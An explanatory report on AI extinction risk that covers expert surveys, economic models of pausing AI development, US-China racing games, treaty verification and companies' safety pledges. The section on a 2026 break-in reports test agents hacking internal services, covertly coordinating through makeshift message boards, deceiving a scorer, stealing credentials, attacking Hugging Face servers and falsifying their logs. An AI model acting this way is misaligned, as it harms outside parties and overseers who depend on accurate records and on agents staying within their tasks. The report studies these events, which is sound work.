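Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, their median estimate was near 50 percent, ten times the researchers' 2023 figure. People who attend such an event are probably already worried about AI.

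Surveys with a lower threshold for catastrophe report higher probabilities, but they disagree with each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 62 percent chance to a single AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, even with a deadline twenty years later. The risks in the first study overlap, but that hardly explains a gap of this size.

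The surveys support the limited conclusion that a large share of the AI researchers who answer such questions consider the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment more than negligible, and that this share has grown. The researchers disagree on the remedy. Asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. A much larger share, 72 percent, wanted more research on AI safety.

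### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important evidence of 2026 comes from an accident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. The behaviour had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access. It tried to break into Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, and information from the board, to reach the internet.

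A month later, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not have to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

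The next day it started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off so that the test would measure their full ability. Each agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They built a new message board by writing messages into folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July.

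Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, but the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their logs and reject a flag they had not captured in the intended way, so they set out to deceive it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the group would learn from the results.

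The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July another uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials. About 700 agents joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They ran code on 41 production server processes, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, although early accounts described them as looking for the test's answers.

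The agents also studied how to falsify their own logs. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran, though only on a small scale.

METR based its account of what the agents did on the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts, but its investigation had gaps elsewhere. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removals. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, so METR could not establish how the models had learned to behave this way.

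### What the break-in says about extinction

The break-in is strong evidence for two steps of the extinction argument. The agents had the harmless goal of passing a test, yet they stole credentials, crossed boundaries they had recognised and worked on hiding the evidence. Earlier laboratory demonstrations were weak evidence because researchers had provoked the behaviour. Nobody asked for it in this case, and OpenAI noticed the break-in only six days after it ended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security.

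There is much less evidence for the remaining steps. The reports describe no attempt to harm people or hold power after the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The activity faded when the agents' runs ended, and both companies could repair the damage. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That claim is untested, but because safeguards were missing, the incident is a poor guide to how often released products would act this way.

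How much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose one official puts the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Both think such a break-in was 90 percent likely by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and 30 percent likely if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by 90/30, or three. The first official moves from 10 to 25 percent and the second from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 80, even though both officials saw the same evidence.

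An official who thought the break-in was equally likely whether or not AI poses an extinction risk should not change their estimate of that risk. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this position, because they expect early failures that people can still correct. The incident therefore supports rules on testing and containment, where the failure has already happened, more than it supports a higher estimate of extinction risk.

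### Waiting for better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and to change course faster when new evidence arrives. This guards against writing rules too early, which can make errors hard to correct because companies build their procedures around the rules and officials defend them. A law based on what looked dangerous in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots that give bad answers and ignored AI agents inside a laboratory.

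Waiting for stronger evidence has its own bias, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the Lucretius problem in *Dark Speculation*. It is the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones. They think AI is worse than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can even list all the possible outcomes.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on a practice in American terrorism insurance. The government gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks what they would lose. Under the proposal, one team would write such stories about AI, and a separate team of insurance analysts would estimate the probability and cost of each.

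The expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose known AI accidents cost $10 million a year. A scenario that has never occurred, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of costing $100 billion, adds another $100 million. An analyst who counts only past accidents would miss $100 million of the $110 million total. Spelling out every stage of a scenario can also calm people, because a frightening idea may then look unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, since the one-in-a-thousand figure is a judgment and insurers have no experience of pricing extinction, but critics can challenge specific assumptions.

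### Rules that produce evidence

Some rules are meant mainly to find out how large the danger is. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and want governments to urgently learn more about automated AI research. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations after serious incidents. Investigators would ask whether the agents' behaviour came from particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's fixes address the cause. A full inquiry could take months and would need extensive access to the company. Unless the law requires an inquiry, the company decides whether one takes place and what it covers.

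Such rules appeal to people who disagree about the risk, though for different reasons. In the first worked example on precaution, letting a system proceed was worth 100 if it was benign and −10,000 if it was dangerous, and restricting it was worth 60. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses one dangerous system in five. An official who puts the danger at 0.01 percent would let the system proceed without a test, so the test is worth about 0.8 units to them because it would probably catch a dangerous system. An official who starts at 5 percent still sees a danger of about 1 percent after the system passes. That is above the 0.4 percent threshold for restriction, so the test doesn't change the decision. For this official to let a system that passes proceed, the test would have to miss fewer than about one dangerous system in 13.

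Sceptics can support imperfect tests as an inexpensive way to detect danger, while people who are already worried would need much better tests before relaxing a rule. Tests are of little use for justifying that relaxation if a model can detect them and change its behaviour to pass.

The sceptics should reconsider if a break-in like the one in July happened with a released product and all its safeguards running, or if agents pursued a hidden aim over months. They should also reconsider if a dangerous ability appeared at full strength with no milder form before it. That would contradict the continuity that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on. Narayanan himself says the theory may stop holding if AI develops its successors without people.

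Supporters of precaution should worry less if investigators traced the July behaviour to a training fault and the repair still worked in stronger models. They should also worry somewhat less if outsiders planted hidden goals in some models and developers reliably found them all without being told which models had them. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably remain unconvinced, because these successes would all involve models too weak to escape. A theory that predicts how a model's goals will develop as it becomes more capable could change their minds, but nobody has one.

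## What slowing AI development would cost and what it would gain

Better tests and a theory of how AI models acquire their goals would take time to develop, and governments could gain that time by slowing AI development. A delay would give people time to learn how dangerous AI is before they do something irreversible, and give researchers time to develop protections, such as reliable ways to control a model. But it would also postpone AI's benefits, and a rival that does not slow down may take the lead. Several economists have built mathematical models of this trade-off, which help identify the facts the decision depends on but cannot measure the danger.

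### How risk adds up over time

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). At 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within that year is about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because this kind of catastrophe can happen only once.

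Gan's analysis of pacing uses a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2014 between two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a dangerous model in the world, and it grows with every month the model exists. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, regardless of how long that takes.

Suppose a company improves its model in ten steps. In this invented example, each step adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and so does every two months of running the models.

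| Schedule | Hazard from steps | Hazard from time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One month per step** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| **Two months per step, no new protection** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| **Two months per step, new protection halves every hazard** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |

Slowing AI development increases the risk of catastrophe if nobody uses the extra time well, because the company takes the same risky steps and is exposed to each dangerous AI model for longer. Gan gets the same result in a more detailed model. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points.

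### Adopting a technology that may turn out to be harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies the value of learning about a danger. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Nobody knows whether a disaster will come, but people become more confident that none will with every year that passes without one.

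In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent, and if one does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would cost an affected sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

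The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes a disaster more damaging. And when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the faster technology should come into use earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but then take much longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

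Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies do not bear. If it cannot set a separate tax for every sector, it could temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where the potential harm is greatest.

This model fits a harmful but survivable technology better than it fits extinction, because society continues after the disaster and many sectors go back to the old technology. People in the model also learn as time passes, but years without a disaster are reassuring only if the disaster could have happened during them. If the danger comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet, ten safe years with weaker ones are poor evidence about it. The 20 percent figure comes from a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about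 10 percent, which Acemoglu and Lensman doubled to allow for lesser disasters.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) calculates how long society should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

AI development should continue as long as another year of growth is worth more than another year of risk. How much the risk matters depends on how much people value being alive. By American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that threshold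 is 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then rises very slowly, so society should keep using AI for 40 years. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, and it is 1 under logarithmic utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before.

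| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop at once in all three cases, because the growth rate divided by the risk is then only 5, and Americans already value a year of life at six times their consumption.

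Well-being has an upper limit when the coefficient is above 1. When the coefficient is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Well-being is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. A single gamble on infinite wealth would therefore be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven. That chance would have to be lower still if people would also grow richer without AI.

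Jones makes an exception for technologies that help people live longer because, as people get more of each, the value of another year of life falls more slowly than the value of another television. According to notes on a talk by Jones for Markus Academy (2023), an online economics series at Princeton, the acceptable risk becomes much higher once AI reduces deaths. For example, someone with 40 years left who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent chance of death for the chance to live 80 more.

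But that is a reason to use AI at some point, and a slowdown would only postpone the benefit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose AI could prevent all of those deaths from its first day. A year's delay would still save more of the people alive today than would die because of it, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if AI prevented only some of the deaths, or if the calculation included future generations.

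Jones uses American figures, and poorer people would choose differently. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. That person would accept even the 2 percent yearly risk for a few years in exchange for faster growth. Countries that agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about slowing down.

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". In the logarithmic case, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent cuts the time society should use AI from 40 years to none, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the risk estimate matters less, because society should use such a dangerous technology for a few years at most.

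### Speed limits for companies that know more than regulators

Jones assumes a decision-maker who wants the best for everyone. In practice, companies decide how fast to develop AI. They know more about their models than a regulator does, and they may gain more from success or care less about the harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the best policy under these conditions.

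In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company learns about a new technology by developing it further and by waiting for side effects to appear. Development is irreversible, while waiting postpones the benefits. The regulator may use taxes, fixed limits or any mix of the two, but does not know what the company will find out or exactly what the company wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the technology may have advanced by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as new information comes in. For example, a regulator might let training runs double in size each year but withhold the next doubling after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

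The proof begins with the path the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself, with only the information the regulator has. No policy can guarantee a better result than this path, because the company may know nothing more than the regulator. The regulator then makes the path a legal maximum. A company that develops the technology as fast as the law allows follows the regulator's plan, and one that goes more slowly must have learned something worrying, or expect that it might. The company is more eager to go ahead than the regulator, so any news bad enough to slow the company down would have slowed the regulator down too. Society therefore does at least as well as it would under the regulator's plan.

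Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), that a tax does not give the same protection as a hard limit, which prevents a company from carrying on when a regulator with the same information would stop. Under a tax, the company may keep getting mildly good news, just good enough to make it pay and continue.

The "worst case" in the proof refers to what the company privately knows and wants, not to the worst thing AI could do, so the result does not support maximin. A regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high. The model has a single company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

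They also think the 2023 call for a six-month pause now "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in a version dated 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in did comparatively little lasting damage, and it taught researchers things they could hardly have learned from GPT-4. But a good outcome does not show that a risk was worth taking, since even reckless acts often end without harm.

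### When a pause helps most

Koh and Sanguanmoo focus on learning, but their result also holds if researchers can make a harmful technology safer over time. If a pause is mainly for protection, a government has to decide when to pause. Gan's test for a good pause comes partly from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper in which Bostrom considers the interests of people already alive. Under this test, waiting a month is worthwhile if that month's safety research removes more future hazard than people face by living with the current model for another month.

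In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At the start, the cumulative hazard still to come is 1.39. A month of research at the usual level removes about 0.12 of this, while waiting adds only 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. After about 16 months, a pause is no longer worthwhile, because the current model is by then very dangerous and little future hazard is left to reduce.

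Bostrom points out that a later pause can be worth more, because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which companies move their capability research compute to safety. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, pausing immediately is best and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Gan also considers a case in which productivity triples over the period and half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. A government that waited could easily lose this small advantage by misjudging when to pause.

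A pause can also backfire. Bostrom's paper lists the danger of a compute overhang, in which chips pile up during the pause and companies then advance very quickly. In Gan's model, this rapid catching up helps because the world spends less time with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything. But this result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If haste makes developers miss warning signs, the overhang could raise the risk.

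### What a year's delay might buy

Gan's main calculation concerns a government that wants to promise limits on both the monthly hazard and the delay. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government allows 12 more, so development must finish within 30 months. The combined hazard from three companies must never exceed 4.9 percent a month.

Without any protection, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, people would lose control after about 11 days on average. The hazard is about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. If companies used all their compute for safety research, each halving would take almost three months, and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months.

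That is less than 30 months, but the companies also need compute to develop the model. The estimate of 17.2 months also depends on the assumed productivity of safety research. If research were only half as productive, the reduction would take more than 34 months, and the two promises could not both be kept under any rule. They can both be kept only if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed level.

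Gan then describes a policy that would keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the companies use all their compute for safety research. Their total compute quadruples in that time, so they can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of their compute instead of half. They use the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30. The policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

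| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 1 | 75% | None |
| **12 months of safety research first, then all spare compute to safety** | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| **The same policy** | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| **7.5 months of safety research first, then 40% of compute to safety** | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The entire loss falls in the first two years, which would be hard for a company that depends on their payments. The last row shows that a government that knew safety research was as productive as assumed could keep both promises at less than a third of the cost.

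Most of the improvement comes from the safety research, because a 4.9 percent hazard in each of 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that enforced the limit without making sure the research succeeded could be no safer than if development had continued at full speed.

All these results depend on forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the extra year. It also guessed that a strict cap on risk would reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that such a cap would work like a 12-month pause, and calculated from this that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, an effect nobody has measured.

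Other forecasters put the risk of full-speed development much lower, at 25 percent or less. Gan finds that safety research would have to be just as productive for the policy to work in those cases, but only because the permitted hazard is lower in the same proportion. The more serious uncertainty is whether lessons from early models protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the policy works only if safety research is more productive than assumed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that methods tested on weak models may fail on the first strong one, a year of such research might reduce the risk very little.

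### Safety research without a delay

Companies could also take the extra compute for safety research from the compute that serves customers, rather than from capability research. Gan studies this option in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). New capabilities then arrive on their original dates, so the companies keep their lead. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent.

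This is a large reduction for a modest sacrifice, but 51 percent is still far above the 8 percent in the plan that uses the extra year. Taking compute from research is also a smaller sacrifice than taking it from customers when research already uses more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, because losing a little then causes only a short delay. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it should cut capability research too.

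### When racing is rational

Any plan that delays new capabilities is harder to defend when a rival may not slow down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the United States and China can each race or hold back. If either races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 1,000, an expected loss of 100 each. A country that races alone wins a prize worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and if both hold back, they share it safely. The table gives the results for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

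| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 50 | −100 |
| **United States races** | 0 | −50 |

The United States does better by matching China's choice, whether China holds back or races. Both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but each may race because it expects the other to.

Restraint would be even harder if the loss from a catastrophe were only 200. The United States would then get 80 by racing while China held back, more than the 50 from sharing the prize. It would also do better by racing if China raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 30 instead of 50. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan (2026) describes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, leads to a similar conclusion: mutual restraint can be stable once the expected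 loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan is more pessimistic about a race that has already started. In the table, if China is racing, the United States faces an expected loss of 100 from catastrophe whether it races or not, so its choice depends only on the chance of the prize, which is worth 50. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to a million would not change this. Tan therefore expects that neither a greater danger nor "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) would stop the race.

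This argument depends on the assumption that a second racer does not make catastrophe more likely. Suppose instead that a second racer raises the probability from 10 to 20 percent, because both sides skip safety tests to stay ahead. Racing against China is then worth 50 − 200, or −150, while holding back is still worth −100, so the United States should hold back even though China is racing. In this example, any increase of more than five percentage points makes holding back the better choice, and a worse catastrophe would lower that threshold.

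Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. If the winner received 60 and the runner-up 40, racing against China would bring an expected gain of only 10 over holding back, and a small additional risk would outweigh it. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the prize and liability for unsafe deployment. If powerful technology spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, countries also have less reason to race, because the first to build it would not immediately gain a decisive advantage.

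### How large is the American lead?

The size of its lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone without being overtaken. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one. The project thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Catching up can take longer than the lead itself because a country with fewer chips may need a year to make the progress that the leader made in eight months.

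Both figures are estimates, and Gan's results depend heavily on them. If the rival could catch up in six months, the companies would have 24 months instead of 30. For both promises to be possible, safety research would then have to be at least 0.72 rather than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. The lead could also disappear suddenly if someone stole the weights of the best American model, which gives supporters of a slowdown a strong reason to want better security first.

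In Gan's scenario, if safety research is half as productive as assumed, the companies need more than 34 months, which is longer than the United States can slow down alone. If China agreed to slow down too, the deadline might move far enough to give the companies that time.

### What inspectors would have to verify

Neither country is likely to keep such an agreement unless it can check what the other is doing. Some of this checking is feasible. Gan's companion paper cites research finding that large amounts of compute are detectable, that monitoring chips can verify limits on big training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, partly because genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

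The rules that are easiest to verify offer less protection. If a pause required all chips to serve customers, any training would be a violation, so inspectors would know what to look for. The basic inspections that Ro Khanna wants to negotiate with Beijing might be enough to verify this. But safety researchers would have no compute of their own, and in Gan's scenario safety knowledge would grow at half the usual rate. If companies instead moved their capability research compute to safety, safety knowledge would grow at more than twice the usual rate, but China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's safety research was not secretly producing stronger models.

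Cheating also becomes easier as countries acquire more chips, for the same reason that compute floors lose their effect. If a country used half of its compute for capability research before the agreement, and its total compute quadruples every year, it can match that effort with about 3 percent of its compute after two years. Inspectors would have to find an ever smaller share of the total. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would avoid this problem, though it would cost customers more.

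Inspectors may also have little time. At full speed in Gan's scenario, AI passes through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, which also carry three quarters of the danger. A country that broke the agreement then could finish before the next annual inspection began. Tan, too, expects verification to work better early in development than near the end, when one side may be tempted to abandon the agreement and try to win. By then, the two governments would need to be monitoring the chips continuously and to have already agreed how to respond to a violation.

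## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

For now, most protection against extinction risk depends on AI companies keeping their promises. They have been making joint promises to governments since July 2023, which is long enough to compare some of those promises with what the companies did.

### What companies could show for their White House promises

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored the 15 companies that signed the eight White House commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent.

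The commitments were too broad to score, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators taken from the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

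A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues scored undisclosed work the same as no work because the companies had made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. Giving credit for undisclosed work would also have meant trusting the companies whose conduct was in question. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything.

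This matters most for the security of model weights, where the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, an average of 17 percent, and 11 earned none. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, since the details could help thieves, and some of the 11 hardly develop models at all. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

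Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they make no models that produce either. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, and only those two had tested for every danger the White House listed.

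Companies did best at keeping promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Half showed no evidence of keeping their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

The study can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because a company that already tested its models earned the points without doing anything new. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent, but the members are also large developers with more money and more reason to test. A high score also doesn't mean that a company is safe. OpenAI, the top scorer, had promised to test its models before release, and about 18 months after the period the study covers, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

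### Grades from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do, whether or not they promised to do it. For the summer edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas closest to extinction risk.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
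|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area. The reviewers gave some credit for work on monitoring models and examining their internals, but doubted it would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

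The institute has a stake in the grades it gives, because low grades help its campaign for AI regulation. It started that multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026, and had earlier organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the Statement on Superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. The press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes one of them, Stuart Russell, asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a standard no company could meet.

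The letter grades therefore measure how far companies are from what worried experts want. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible could accept all the evidence and still give much higher grades. The institute's politics explain less of the ranking, because it opposes the race to superintelligence whoever is running it, yet places Anthropic far above xAI. The ranking may still be unfair, because reviewers had less information about Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer the institute's survey, and three of those four failed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

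### What happened to the promises to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anyone can check this claim, unlike a grade, by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not fully kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how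 the levels worked, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4. The current policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the first version had promised. Anthropic's main list of revisions did not mention the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

The change in February 2026 was much larger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it wanted to avoid slowing its development. The underlying argument is familiar, that stopping alone only lets a rival get ahead.

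Other developers had already made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a rival has released such a system.

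Each exception is reasonable for a single company, but together they remove most of the original promise. At most one company can have a significant lead at a time, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause, and none would in a close race. Extinction risk is probably greatest in a close race, because companies then have the most reason to skip safety work.

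Anthropic's new condition is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise, which was to stop if no safeguard was good enough and made no exception for a company without a lead. But the Seoul text allows revisions, so Anthropic can say that it openly changed the promise instead of breaking it, though that doesn't help anyone who had relied on the original.

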